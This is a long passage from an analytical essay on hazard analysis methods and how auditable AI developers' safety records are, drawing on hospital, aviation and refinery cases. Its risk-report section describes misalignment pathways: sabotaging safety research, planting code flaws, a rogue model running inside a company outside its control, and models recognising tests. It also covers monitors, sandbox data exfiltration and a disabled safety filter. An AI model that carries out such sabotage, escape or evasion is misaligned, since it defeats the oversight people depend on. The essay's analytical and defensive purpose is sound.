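Radiotherapy departments provide a larger but messier body of evidence. Hindmarsh, Dieterich and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy*, collected 62 hazard analyses, three-quarters of which used FMEA. The analyses overlapped too little for them to compare the findings as they had hoped. They extracted 579 high-risk failures in patient treatment from 54 of the analyses, and about 317 of these were distinct. Some of this variety reflects real differences in the departments' machines and techniques.

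One of the 62 analyses covered the same type of treatment at three sites, which listed 135, 104 and 146 failure modes. The scores varied far more than the lengths of the lists. With the same cut-off for the risk priority number, 22 failure modes counted as high-risk at the first site and 110 at the third. The review gives 115 for the second site, more than the total it lists there, so these counts may be unreliable. The sites may have differed in actual safety, but Hindmarsh and colleagues advise against comparing such scores between sites because the scales and the ways of reaching agreement vary too much.

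Another of the analyses applied both FMEA and STPA to radiosurgery, in which a machine directs a high dose of radiation at a small target. The FMEA produced 132 failure modes, and the STPA produced 83 unsafe control actions with 472 scenarios that could cause them. The larger number of scenarios doesn't show that STPA found more, because the entries are of different kinds and a single failure mode may have several scenarios behind it. Comparing the methods properly would require matching the entries in the two lists, as the researchers did for the warfarin clinic.

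### Checking the lists against incidents

In 2012, Shebl and colleagues compared the teams' lists for the two antibiotics with three years of incident reports from the same trust. Of 52 reports about the drugs, 22 fell within the scope of the FMEAs. The teams had foreseen the type of incident in 13 of these. Of the other nine, seven concerned omitted doses, the most common type of incident in the reports, and two concerned prescriptions for the wrong route of administration.

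In a HAZOP, applying the guide word "no" to the step "give the drug" would identify an omitted dose as a hazard almost immediately. This is an argument for fixed prompts, but nobody ran a HAZOP on the same ward, so we don't know whether the team would have kept the entry. The result does show that two teams who know a process well can both miss its most frequently reported failure, and combining their lists would not have added it.

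The teams' scores also differed from the reports. The teams expected most failures to happen at least once a month, whereas the staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them to recur about once a year. The teams may still have been right. Shebl and colleagues cite a comparison in which hospital reporting systems caught only about 6% of the adverse events found in a review of patient records. At that rate, a failure that happened every month would be reported about twice in three years.

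The low rate of reporting also weakens the figure of 13 out of 22. Those 22 incidents are the ones that somebody noticed and reported, and omitted doses may be easier to notice than a subtle error in monitoring. The researchers sent the finished FMEA to 56 other professionals for a second opinion, but only three replied. One, a consultant, pointed out that the teams had left out checking for allergies and recording the patient's weight and age.

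Major accidents would be a better test than minor incidents because people almost always notice them, but collecting enough of them takes a very long time. *Using Accident Anatomy Analysis and Small Language Models* (Taylor, 2025) describes follow-up studies of 105 process plants whose risks had been analysed over 36 years, using HAZOP among other methods. The plants had 82 major accidents, or just over two a year across the group. A single company could therefore use a poor method for decades without a major accident to reveal it. An AI developer that has had no disaster since adopting a method has learned very little about how many hazards the method misses.

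### A trial of STPA for aviation regulators

The FAA, the American aviation regulator, sponsored an evaluation that seems at first to confirm Leveson and Thomas's claim that STPA finds more than the older methods. In *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024), about 20 FAA specialists, together with experts from NASA and from European, Brazilian and international aviation bodies, learned STPA and tried it on real aircraft systems that other teams had already assessed in the usual way. They then compared their results with the earlier assessments and with safety problems that had emerged in operation, which neither they nor the earlier teams had known about.

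According to the evaluation, the participants found real flaws that the earlier teams had overlooked. All said STPA adds value to current practice, and more than two-thirds agreed on every survey question. About 70 other FAA staff had given similar answers after earlier training courses.

The participants didn't know about the operational problems in advance, which is a real strength. But flaws found in service are ones that the standard assessment failed to remove, so a comparison based on them favours any new method. It cannot reveal hazards that the standard methods caught and STPA would have missed. The evaluation's findings are also the participants' survey answers, which measure what specialists thought after being trained in the method. The lead author, Thomas, also wrote the STPA handbook with Leveson.

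The evaluation's appendix includes a case that is harder to dismiss, a 2014 STPA at the engine maker Rolls-Royce of an engine control system that had passed the standard reviews and flown for two years. The analysis found that one failure could have catastrophic effects through the engine, its controls and its sensors. It also found 30 other causes of unsafe behaviour, and the findings led to several late design changes. Similar systems on other aircraft, which the FAA had approved without STPA, later caused two incidents in which both engines shut down. Thomas and Van Houdt report that the analysis had identified the causes of these incidents years before.

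Other groups later gave the same control system to analysts with ordinary STPA training, to test whether they would reach the same results. The analysts consistently found the known flaws, and teams using the standard methods did not. This suggests that STPA is good at finding cases where software responds wrongly to a situation its designers did not foresee. However, the analysts could all have found the same important flaws and still differed widely in the rest of their findings. The case also comes from a selection of 60 published uses, which probably includes more successes than failures.

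For the coding agent, these comparisons support using STPA on commands that depend on timing and information, such as the duty engineer's order to stop. They don't justify dropping the other methods, because they don't measure what STPA leaves out.

### What an analysis costs

A hazard analysis method is only useful if teams complete the analysis. In *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, Färlin-Helin, Narsakka and colleagues (2026) introduced FMEA in the children's department of a Finnish university hospital. Over six months, teams completed analyses of eight of the 19 candidate processes. Another seven analyses failed for lack of time. In three cases the person responsible for the process thought an analysis was unnecessary, and one unit was interested but had no suitable process.

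Teams of three to six people, including a leader who attended every meeting, spent two to four hours on each completed analysis. The total was about 100 person-hours (hours multiplied by team size) for 59 failure modes and 52 planned corrections. That is a modest effort, under two person-hours per failure mode, but it excludes the leader's preparation and the work of persuading people to take part.

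Färlin-Helin and colleagues conclude that FMEA suits a children's hospital. They show that teams there can complete an FMEA, but they did not test how many failures the teams missed or report whether anyone carried out the corrections. The published table also wrongly gives a failure with scores of 2, 4 and 3 a risk priority number of 36 instead of 24, the product of the scores. Readers can catch this error only because the table prints the separate scores as well as the result.

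The person in charge of a process always decided whether to analyse it. This is practical in a busy hospital, but it lets the people with the most to lose from an unwelcome finding decline the analysis. In the invented company, the team that built the approval step could say that it didn't need a HAZOP, and that decision would not appear in the hazard log unless somebody recorded refusals too.

Hazard analysis continues to create work after the workshop. In the radiotherapy review, 62% of the analyses recommended new or changed procedures, 54% recommended more checks and 44% more training. Very few proposed redesigning the work so that the failure could not happen. As Hindmarsh and colleagues point out, most of these remedies add to the workload, and many are among the less effective kinds. Departments often had no choice, since the source of a failure might be in equipment that only the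 manufacturer could change. An AI developer has less excuse, because it builds the sandbox and the network filter itself. If its analysis mainly recommends more reviews by already tired engineers, the developer is probably correcting the wrong things.

STPA demands more expertise. Thomas and Van Houdt say that a project should include a qualified facilitator, usually someone with years of experience leading large STPA projects, and that reading papers and attending workshops isn't enough. An AI company that starts with just its own staff and the handbook should therefore expect poorer results than those in the aviation cases.

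### Can language models do the work?

If time is the main obstacle, a developer might give the analysis to a language model. Lee, Park and colleagues tested this in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, using GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, LLAMA and Gemini. They gave each model the same prompt and the same piping diagram of a plant, and each produced a worksheet dozens of pages long. They then compared these worksheets with one that experts had prepared. Only 19% to 37% of the models' scenarios were valid in meaning, and most of the suggested safeguards were procedures.

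Those models are well out of date, so the figures are weak evidence of what a current model would achieve with the same diagram. More recently, *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine frontier models on tasks based on 3,000 hazard analyses from the car industry. The models often described hazards plausibly but left out details of the driving situation that were critical to the hazard. They were much worse at assigning the risk class that the industry's safety standard requires, which depends on how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and whether the driver could still control the car. The last of these factors caused many of the errors.

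The best model scored 0.261 on macro-F1, which averages accuracy over the risk classes so that rare ones count as much as common ones. A perfect score is 1, and blind guessing among the standard's five classes would score about 0.2 at most. The reference answers may account for some of the gap between the model's score and a perfect one, since human teams also disagree when they score risks. Even so, a developer shouldn't let a model decide which hazards in the log are serious.

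*From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 papers on language models in safety engineering. The models produced useful candidates quickly, but they missed rare hazards, repeated themselves, gave generic entries and proposed weak remedies. Researchers had mostly tested them on small or public examples. Public examples may have been in a model's training data, so the model could be recalling a published answer. The review recommends testing on unpublished or newly built cases and comparing the results with an expert analysis.

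An expert analysis is an imperfect standard, however. If two groups of people share less than half of their findings, a model that reports something absent from the experts' worksheet may be wrong, or it may have found a hazard they missed. A fair test would also score a second expert team's list in the same way. Alternatively, experts can judge the model's entries directly. *AI-assisted HAZOP* (Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2025) used this design for a portable system that produces drinking water, and experts on the system reviewed the results for coverage, accuracy and usefulness.

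It seems sensible to use a model as a cheap extra participant and have people check its list after they have written their own. If they read the model's list first, they may stop looking once it seems thorough. The invented company should avoid using a model closely related to the coding agent, as it should for its monitors.

The company could use the model's list in the overlap formula, but only after removing the invalid entries. Suppose the human team lists 60 hazards and the model lists 200, of which 60 are valid and 20 match the team's. With only the valid entries, the formula gives 60 × 60 ÷ 20, or 180 hazards. With the full list, it gives 60 × 200 ÷ 20, or 600, because it counts the 140 invalid entries as hazards that the team missed.

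### Trying this on an AI release

The finding that one team's list is incomplete probably applies to AI, but the percentages from hospitals don't. Even within the warfarin clinic, the overlap ranged from almost complete to almost none, so the clinic's results can't be used to predict that a HAZOP of the coding agent would find 37% of its hazards. Lists were incomplete whether the methods were different or the same, even among people who had worked in the process for years. A team analysing a new model has had much less time to learn how it behaves, so there is no obvious reason to expect it to do better.

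A developer can check this on its own product with little effort. The invented company could run two SWIFT workshops of five people and two hours each, which would take 20 person-hours plus the time to match the lists. The workshops should have different facilitators and no contact with each other, and somebody should write down what counts as a match before seeing the results. Both groups need the same description of the product, or the company will be measuring differences in the description. Someone else should then look for anything the description left out.

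If the lists barely overlap, many hazards probably remain unfound and the company should keep searching. Almost complete overlap could mean that the groups found nearly everything, or that they found the same obvious hazards and missed the same obscure ones. The formula gives the same result in both cases, so the company shouldn't count high overlap as evidence for release.

AI developers have an advantage over hospitals because they can often test whether a suspected hazard is real. If only one group thinks an approved address accepts uploads, an engineer can check within minutes by sending a dummy key. A clinic can't test a suspected hazard by giving patients the wrong dose. The company could also repeat the comparison with incident reports using more complete records, because its logs record every command the agent runs and don't depend on a busy nurse filling in a form. It would ask people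 who had not seen the incidents to analyse the product, then count how many types of incident they had foreseen. As with a worksheet, the company would need to redo the count for each new model.

Companies might choose not to publish such results. The aviation specialists warned that firms have little reason to show regulators the weaknesses a new method reveals, because doing so may lengthen certification and invite questions their competitors never face. An AI developer that reported 110 known hazards and an estimated 80 unknown ones would look worse than a rival that ran one workshop, listed 60 hazards and did not estimate how many it had missed.

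## What outsiders can check in AI developers' published records

A developer may not publish any estimate of how many hazards its teams missed, so outsiders usually have to judge its analysis from what it does publish. Companies now publish a lot, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) runs to 186 pages. But the invented company could fill as many pages with test scores and still give outsiders no way to check whether an approved address accepts uploads.

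### Five conditions for an auditable record

An auditor needs to be able to trace each hazard to its safeguards, and each safeguard to the evidence that it works. For the coding agent, she would go from "data flows out of the sandbox" to the upload block, then to a test with a dummy key against a particular version of the address list. If the record covers hazards and safeguards in separate chapters with no links between them, she can't tell which hazards have no safeguard.

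The entries in a hazard analysis should also be dated before the decision they support, because people can write a convincing analysis of something they have already decided to do. The company therefore has to keep old versions of the worksheet. If anyone can overwrite earlier entries, it may look as though the team knew everything from the start.

Open actions and disagreements should stay in the record after the release. Suppose the network team asks for two more weeks to test the upload block and the launch manager refuses. If the final record contains only "upload block: tested", the auditor won't learn that the people who knew the block best thought it needed more testing.

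A record needs to state what the analysis covered and what the team left out. An analysis that covers only the company's own servers may be good, but readers need to know that nobody examined the customer's test system.

A second analyst should be able to repeat the work. To do so, the analyst needs the description of the system, the model version, the method, the prompts and the reasons for dismissing any deviation. The second analyst's list need not match the first. Carlucci and colleagues say that methods like STPA are meant to make analysts' judgements auditable, not to eliminate them. If the lists differ, the analysts can look for where they diverged, such as at a guide word that the first team's leader had crossed out.

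### What chemical plants have to keep

The US process safety rule, which the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued in 1992, covers plants that hold large amounts of certain dangerous chemicals. Each plant must analyse its hazards with one of several named methods, including what-if analysis, HAZOP and FMEA, or with an appropriate equivalent. The analysis must cover previous incidents that could have been catastrophic, the existing controls, and the consequences if those controls fail. The team must include somebody with experience of the process and somebody who knows the method.

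Before starting up a new plant, a company must complete the hazard analysis and resolve the recommendations. It must put the resulting actions on a written schedule, document how it resolved each recommendation, and update the analysis at least every five years. It must keep the analyses, updates and documented resolutions for the life of the process, and workers and their representatives have a right to see the analyses. OSHA's guidance for inspectors allows a company to reject a recommendation only if it gives written reasons, for instance that another measure would protect people equally well.

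The rule covers dates and open actions well. It covers dissent less well, because a team member's objection may go unrecorded if it is overruled before the team settles its recommendations. The rule also doesn't require the team to record every deviation it considered.

IEC's HAZOP standard describes two ways to record the team's results. The team can write down the result of every combination of guide word and property (full recording), or only the combinations that raised a concern and the actions that followed (recording by exception).

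Suppose the invented company's team finds concerns in 40 of its 352 combinations. If the team records by exception, an auditor sees only those 40 rows, with nothing under "reverse" for the network connection. She can't tell whether the team considered uploads and dismissed them, the leader removed the guide word beforehand, or the session ran out of time. A full record might contain the line "Reverse: no credible cause, because the connection only downloads". That line is wrong, but she can refute it in a few minutes with a dummy key, whereas a blank gives her no claim to test.

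Full recording adds 312 rows, most of them uninteresting. The IEC accepts recording by exception but considers it less useful for audits because it doesn't document how thorough the team was. The company could reasonably record network access and approvals in full, since a missed deviation there could be serious, and record the other parts by exception.

### How developers' frameworks compare with the standards

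Frontier safety frameworks are policy statements, so they contain few of the entries an auditor would want, but they give some idea of what records the company is likely to produce. In *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025) compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international risk-management standards, chiefly ISO 31000 and its AI counterpart, ISO/IEC 23894. They chose these five because they were among the longest established.

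The standards offer procedures for finding risks and don't prescribe a list, but the frameworks mostly start from a list, such as cyberattack and biological weapons, with little explanation of how anyone would add to it. Several companies call their risk assessment "holistic" without explaining the word. They mention red-teaming as a way both to discover risks and to test safeguards, but often don't make clear how it helps discover risks. Meta came closer to describing a search for risks, with expert workshops and threat modelling, in which people write scenarios of how different actors could use a model to cause a catastrophe.

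Ziosi and colleagues also had trouble tracing how test results led to decisions. Aviation limits catastrophic failures to fewer than one per billion flight hours, but the AI companies mostly describe their thresholds in words and rarely explain what a test score implies about the likelihood or severity of harm. Companies that use several kinds of test often don't make clear how they combine the results. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), an outside assessment of developers' safety practices, the Future of Life Institute likewise advised Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk.

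Under ISO 14971, the standard for medical devices, a manufacturer may reuse the analysis of a similar device only after systematically studying how the differences could affect the occurrence of hazardous situations. Meta and Anthropic also compared new models with earlier ones, to decide which tests to run or whether a fuller assessment was needed. It is unclear whether they studied the differences in the same way. If they did not, they risked the mistake the invented company would make by copying old worksheet rows to a new agent.

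The frameworks were ahead of the general standards in some respects. Some provided for stress-testing by outsiders and for reporting serious incidents, and some used quick tests to decide when a model needed a deeper evaluation.

The comparison covers policies, not the records that staff keep under them, and companies may well document more internally. The frameworks have also changed since 2025. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (February 2026), Ziosi and colleagues reviewed the research literature rather than individual companies. They sorted the problems they found into three groups: those where experts disagree, those where AI practice conflicts with established risk management, and those where people fail to carry out what experts already agree on. They left out recording and reporting to keep the paper manageable, but undated hazard entries would probably belong in the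 third group, since there is no serious dispute that records should be dated.

Developers have since described their search for risks at greater length, but mainly by listing their sources of information. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI lists model evaluations, literature reviews, market analyses, expert consultation, experience with deployed models and incident investigations. OpenAI also models systemic risks before deployment. Anthropic's page on its voluntary commitments mentions expert consultation, outside evaluations and research on emerging risks. These are sensible sources, but neither list covers how a team goes through a system or when it may stop looking.

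No developer appears to have published a procedure for its current models that is as definite as a HAZOP. OpenAI staff came closer in 2022 with their hazard worksheet for Codex. The STECA study found that the published record often does not identify who is responsible for a safety task, which would leave the worksheet's "owner" column empty.

### Filling a worksheet from a risk report

A risk report should be easier to audit than a framework because it concerns particular models and safeguards. Anthropic's August report, which covers February to July 2026, identifies eight pathways by which a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe. The blogger thezvi sets them out in full in *Anthropic Risk Report*. They include sabotaging safety research, planting flaws in code, and a "persistent rogue internal deployment", in which a model keeps running inside the company but outside its control. The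 table shows an attempt to fill in a worksheet for that pathway and for a safeguard failure that Anthropic disclosed in the same report.

| Worksheet column | A rogue model keeps running inside the company | Contractors use models without the biological-weapons filter |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | Misalignment, which may be known or unknown and may appear widely or only in certain contexts | A flag meant for internal use turned off both the filter and its logs |
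| Consequences | Catastrophic harm | Somebody could have obtained help with a weapon, though Anthropic found no clear case |
| Safeguards | Monitoring, sandboxes, classifiers that block actions, review of code changes | The filter, and the vetting of contractors by outside firms |
| Evidence | Tests of the monitoring, and an argument that the models are poor at acting covertly | A later check of about 133 million exchanges |

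The right-hand column is more concrete because it describes events that had already happened. According to Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité*, the filter was off for eleven months on the platforms where contractors rated the models' answers. About 50,000 people had access, and many of the firms that recruited them could not have screened out even an unsophisticated malicious actor.

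Anthropic later used a model to check the exchanges, and it flagged 1,197 of them. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, deliberate red-teaming had produced 378, and 62 remained. Staff read those 62 and a sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts, and found nothing clearly malicious. An outsider can follow these steps and object to one of them, for instance by asking how many dangerous exchanges the model missed.

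Anthropic's previous report, from February, did not treat the contractor platforms as a source of risk, according to the Russian news article *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026). A reader could have checked every safeguard in that report without learning that the filter didn't run there. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that Anthropic has revised its February verdict. According to Clubic, it now rates the risk from chemical and biological weapons as "low but not negligible" instead of "very low".

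The flag also caused a common-cause failure, because it disabled both the filter and the logs that should have shown that the filter was off. A team that had traced what could disable each of them would have had a good chance of listing the flag under both.

The left-hand column is harder to check because its evidence is mostly an argument. Anthropic organises its discussion of misalignment by claims instead of hazards. It has to cover dangers that nobody has seen yet, so this is understandable, but a reader who wants the safeguards for one pathway must collect them from several claims and an appendix. The argument starts from a formula much like the one in LOPA. For each kind of misalignment,

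expected harm = probability that it occurs × harm if it occurs × share of that harm the safeguards fail to prevent.

thezvi accepts that the formula is true but doubts its usefulness, since nobody knows how to measure the terms. Anthropic states its main claims in words. It calls the expected harm from known misalignment "low" and unknown severe misalignment of a pervasive kind "very unlikely". A second analyst can dispute these judgements but can't recompute the result.

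The claims also depend on one another. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do much harm without being noticed. Anthropic acknowledges that if this is false, many of the other claims fail too. Counting the claims as separate reasons for confidence would repeat the error of multiplying the miss rates of two monitors that depend on the same model service. Anthropic allowed for some of this uncertainty by rating the risk "low", although by its own account the claims imply a "very low" risk. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) adds that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents for the change.

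The table omits two of the worksheet's columns, the owner and the open action. The misalignment section has headings for limitations, for the review before internal deployment and for "looking forward", but none for the people responsible for each safeguard or for unfinished work and its deadlines. Anthropic may well track both internally, but unless it publishes them, a reader of the next report will find it hard to tell whether the company did what it had planned.

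The report handles scope better, with one section on what the misalignment assessment leaves out and another on four ways it could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than Anthropic believes. The assessment excludes honest mistakes and sloppy code, so an agent that deleted a customer's files to free disk space might not count. thezvi disputes the report's claim that the threat modelling is sufficient. In his view, a company that lists eight dangers and has an answer for each has learned little about the ones it didn't list. The missing contractor platforms support his view, although they belonged to a different part of the assessment.

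The analysis in any report that looks back over several months is hard to date. Anthropic was already using the models it assessed, so a reader can't tell which parts of the analysis existed when the company first decided to use them. Dated versions of the internal review would show this.

The report includes disagreement from an instance of Anthropic's own model, Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic gave the model access to internal documents, source code and many of the company's Slack channels, and asked it to review the misalignment section. According to Clubic, the review took 24 minutes. The model wrote that the section was honest overall but that one passage was more reassuring than the full record supported, because a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly. It also wrote that Anthropic had left out the most informative incident. Anthropic called the criticism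 fair and published it.

This review is more than most companies offer, and its criticisms are specific enough to follow up. But the reviewer was itself one of the company's models under assessment. An auditor would also want to know whether any employee objected and what happened to the objection.

The omitted incident shows how redactions can limit an audit. Readers know that something informative is missing but can't judge how much it would change the conclusion. In February, Anthropic withheld a whole appendix, including its title. Anthropic's April report on Mythos Preview gives two general reasons for redactions: the text could increase the risk of misuse or reveal commercially sensitive information. Anthropic has a good case for the first reason, but readers can't assess either one without knowing which reason applies to each redaction.

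### What the law requires developers to write down

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes furthest towards requiring a hazard log. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter requires a structured process for identifying systemic risks. The developer compiles a list of possible risks, considers which could arise from its model, and writes scenarios for those it identifies. It always includes four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The code doesn't prescribe a method such as HAZOP.

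When a developer puts a model on the market, it must give the EU's AI Office a report explaining why it considers the model's risks acceptable, how it reached that decision, and under what foreseeable conditions its reasoning would no longer hold. The last item is particularly useful because an auditor can see in advance what should make the company reopen its analysis. The report also includes random samples of inputs and outputs from the model's evaluations, so the AI Office can check the company's reading of its own tests. Developers keep their documentation for at least ten years, but the public gets at most a summary.

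California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on publication. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and of outside evaluators' role. It also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

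A developer may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must then describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. These requirements would help with gaps like the ones in Anthropic's reports, but the law doesn't require developers to list every hazard they considered or link hazards to safeguards. OpenAI's governance framework addresses both the European and the Californian requirements, so the differences between the two affect what a single company records.

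New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it in June 2025, would have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for a third party to replicate them, and to keep those records for as long as the model was in use plus five years. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law, which has no such rule.

These laws mainly cover models that a company is releasing or already using. In September 2026, OpenAI called for safety cases before frontier training runs, which would move the dated record much earlier. There would be no finished model to test yet, so the evidence would have to come from earlier models and from the containment around the new one. A team could run a HAZOP on the training sandbox, try to send data out of it, and put the results in the safety case.

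A safety case is poorly suited to recording doubts because its purpose is to persuade. The company would still need the underlying log, including the unfinished actions and the hazards nobody could rule out.

### Publishing a summary and keeping the full record confidential

An auditable record can also help attackers. If a worksheet row names the approved address that accepts uploads, an outsider can learn from it where to send stolen keys. This is a reason to withhold such details, but not the whole row, because an attacker gains almost nothing from learning that a company worries about uploads and has tested for them.

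The company could therefore publish a summary of each row and keep the rest for an auditor:

| | Public summary | Confidential record |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Data can leave the sandbox | Data can leave through a named address |
| Safeguard | Restriction on uploads | The exact filter rules and their known gaps |
| Evidence | Date of the test, number of addresses tried, number that failed | Commands, results and version of the address list |
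| Open action | One, due within 30 days | The fix, the engineer responsible and any objections |
| Withheld | Security details | Nothing |

If every row keeps the same number in both versions, readers can see how many rows the company has withheld and whether an open action disappears from one report to the next. Some details also become less sensitive over time. Once the company has closed the upload route, for example, it could publish most of the row.

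The company could also address doubts about when the record was written by publishing a hash of the full record on the day of the decision. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and any change to the file produces a different code. An auditor who reads the record a year later can compute the hash again and compare it with the published one. A match shows that the record existed in that form on the day of the decision, but not that its entries were true.

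Chemical plants already have a similar arrangement. OSHA's rule requires a company to give the people who analyse its hazards whatever information they need, including trade secrets, though the company may ask them to sign a confidentiality agreement. The EU code also separates the full report for the AI Office from the public summary, and Carlucci and colleagues proposed the same division for figures on safeguards that weaken over time.

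Anthropic has tried parts of this with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR (2026) received non-public material for a review of one section of the February report, and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the internal version of the August report.

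An auditor with the internal version can check whether the public one is a fair summary of it. To check the internal version itself, she also needs the test results, logs and worksheets. For example, when the filter was off for eleven months, the switched-off logs had no record of the traffic, so Anthropic had to find it in the raw transcripts.

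## Accident inquiries into hazard records that looked complete

Accident investigators usually see the internal records that readers of a published risk report don't see, and can compare those records with what went wrong. Before each of the three accidents below, one team had assessed the hazards and somebody else had checked or accepted the assessment.

### A fire hazard that became "tolerable"

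On 2 September 2006, a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and caught fire on a hot-air duct.

Engineers had created this danger in stages. They fitted the duct in about 1969, extended the hot ducting in about 1979 and installed permanent mid-air refuelling equipment in about 1989. Someone who analysed only the refuelling equipment could easily have missed the fire risk, because an overflow was most dangerous when combined with the duct.

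From 2002, British rules required safety cases for military aircraft. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod's safety case, and a project team at the Ministry of Defence carried out the third. The defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reprints the inquiry's executive summary, which gives enough detail to follow the entry for the duct, hazard H73:

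| Who | What they did |
|---|---|
| BAE Systems, in its reports | Left H73 "Open" and "Unclassified", without a proper assessment |
| BAE Systems, at the handover meetings in 2004 | Gave the impression that the work was complete, and did not disclose how many hazards were still open |
| QinetiQ | Signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports |
| The ministry's project team | Signed off the work without reading the reports carefully, and later rated H73 "Tolerable" |

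BAE had left 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified. Hazard H73 was in both groups, so the figures overlap, and between 40% and 70% of the hazards lacked a finished assessment.

According to a news report reposted in the forum thread *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*, the officer who led the project team told the inquest that an August 2004 meeting had graded an explosion in that part of the aircraft as "improbable". He admitted that the grade should have been higher. The low grade would help explain the final rating, because a team can call even a catastrophic hazard tolerable if it thinks the event will almost never happen.

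QinetiQ probably didn't need special insight to catch the problem. BAE had not falsely claimed that H73 was safe, and a careful reader of the reports should have noticed how much work remained. The later change from "Open" to "Tolerable" was worse for anyone auditing the record, because it made an unresolved hazard look like one that somebody had investigated and accepted.

Many of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. That is weak evidence, because a fleet with a one-in-thirty chance of such a fire each year would still have a 36% chance of going 30 years without one. A hot-air duct had also ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004, before the safety case was finished, and the inquiry concluded that this should have been a wake-up call.

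The people who flew and maintained the Nimrod aircraft could have challenged the analysis, but nobody had asked them. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) reports that no one at the Nimrods' home base had helped write the safety case, and very few there knew it existed.

### Boeing's assumptions about pilots

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters* explains that the position of the engines tended to raise the aircraft's nose, which can lead to a stall, so Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose down. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS when it should not have activated.

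The House Transportation Committee of the US Congress investigated for 18 months. Its findings allow a rough reconstruction of Boeing's hazard assessment as a worksheet row, though the wording here is not Boeing's:

| Worksheet column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Deviation | MCAS pushes the nose down when it should not |
| Cause | A wrong reading from the single sensor it relies on |
| Classification | Not a safety-critical system |
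| Safeguard | The pilots recognise the problem and correct it in time |
| Evidence | Assumptions about how quickly pilots respond |

The classification affected how closely anyone looked at the other columns. According to the committee's preliminary report, as quoted by Good Morning America, Boeing should have classified MCAS as safety-critical, and it played down the software's novelty to avoid closer FAA scrutiny and extra pilot training.

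The safeguard depended on pilots who knew little about MCAS, the system they were supposed to correct. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists this reliance among Boeing's faulty assumptions, and Business Jet Traveler reports that the committee also faulted the assumed response times. The pilot manual did not mention MCAS. In both crashes, the pilots faced several alarms at once, and Good Morning America reported that accident investigators thought this probably added to the confusion. Under LOPA's rules, a team could not count the pilots as an independent safeguard if the fault that triggers MCAS also distracts them.

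Boeing changed MCAS during development but, according to AirlineGeeks, did not share critical changes with the FAA. It was also slow to submit a formal safety risk assessment and presented the software as a modification of an existing system. An FAA specialist who carefully checked the earlier description could therefore have approved an analysis of software Boeing no longer planned to install.

The FAA also delegates part of its checking to employees of the manufacturer. Critics told the committee's investigators, or argued publicly, that this creates a conflict of interest, and the committee's final report lists "conflicted representation" as one of its five main factors. Having the FAA's own staff involved did not solve this problem, because managers could overrule them. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020) reports the finding that FAA managers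 overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request. According to CBS News' *House panel blasts Boeing and FAA over fatal 737 Max crashes*, several Boeing engineers and test pilots had also raised concerns about the software, but the company did not fix the problems.

The FAA had found that the aircraft complied with existing standards. In December 2019, House Democrats released an FAA estimate that, without changes to MCAS, the fleet could have more than 15 fatal crashes over about 45 years. The FAA's head, Stephen Dickson, conceded that certification could improve but rejected the claim that the system was broken.

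### Safeguards that existed only on the worksheet

On 2 April 2010, a heat exchanger ruptured at Tesoro's oil refinery in Anacortes, Washington. Hydrogen and naphtha, a flammable liquid, escaped at more than 500°F and caught fire, killing seven workers.

The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) traced the rupture to high-temperature hydrogen attack, in which hot hydrogen under pressure enters carbon steel and causes cracks. Engineers predict this damage with Nelson curves, which show the temperatures and hydrogen pressures above which a given steel is at risk.

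Shell Oil, which owned the refinery until 1998, had identified this very hazard in a 1996 analysis. The CSB's *Catastrophic Rupture of Heat Exchanger* (2014) compares the safeguards that Shell's team listed with what was actually there:

| Safeguard in the 1996 entry | What investigators found |
|---|---|
| Inspection programme | Nobody had ever inspected this exchanger for hydrogen attack |
| Monitoring, with temperature limits based on the Nelson curve | No instrument measured the temperature at the exchanger's inlet |
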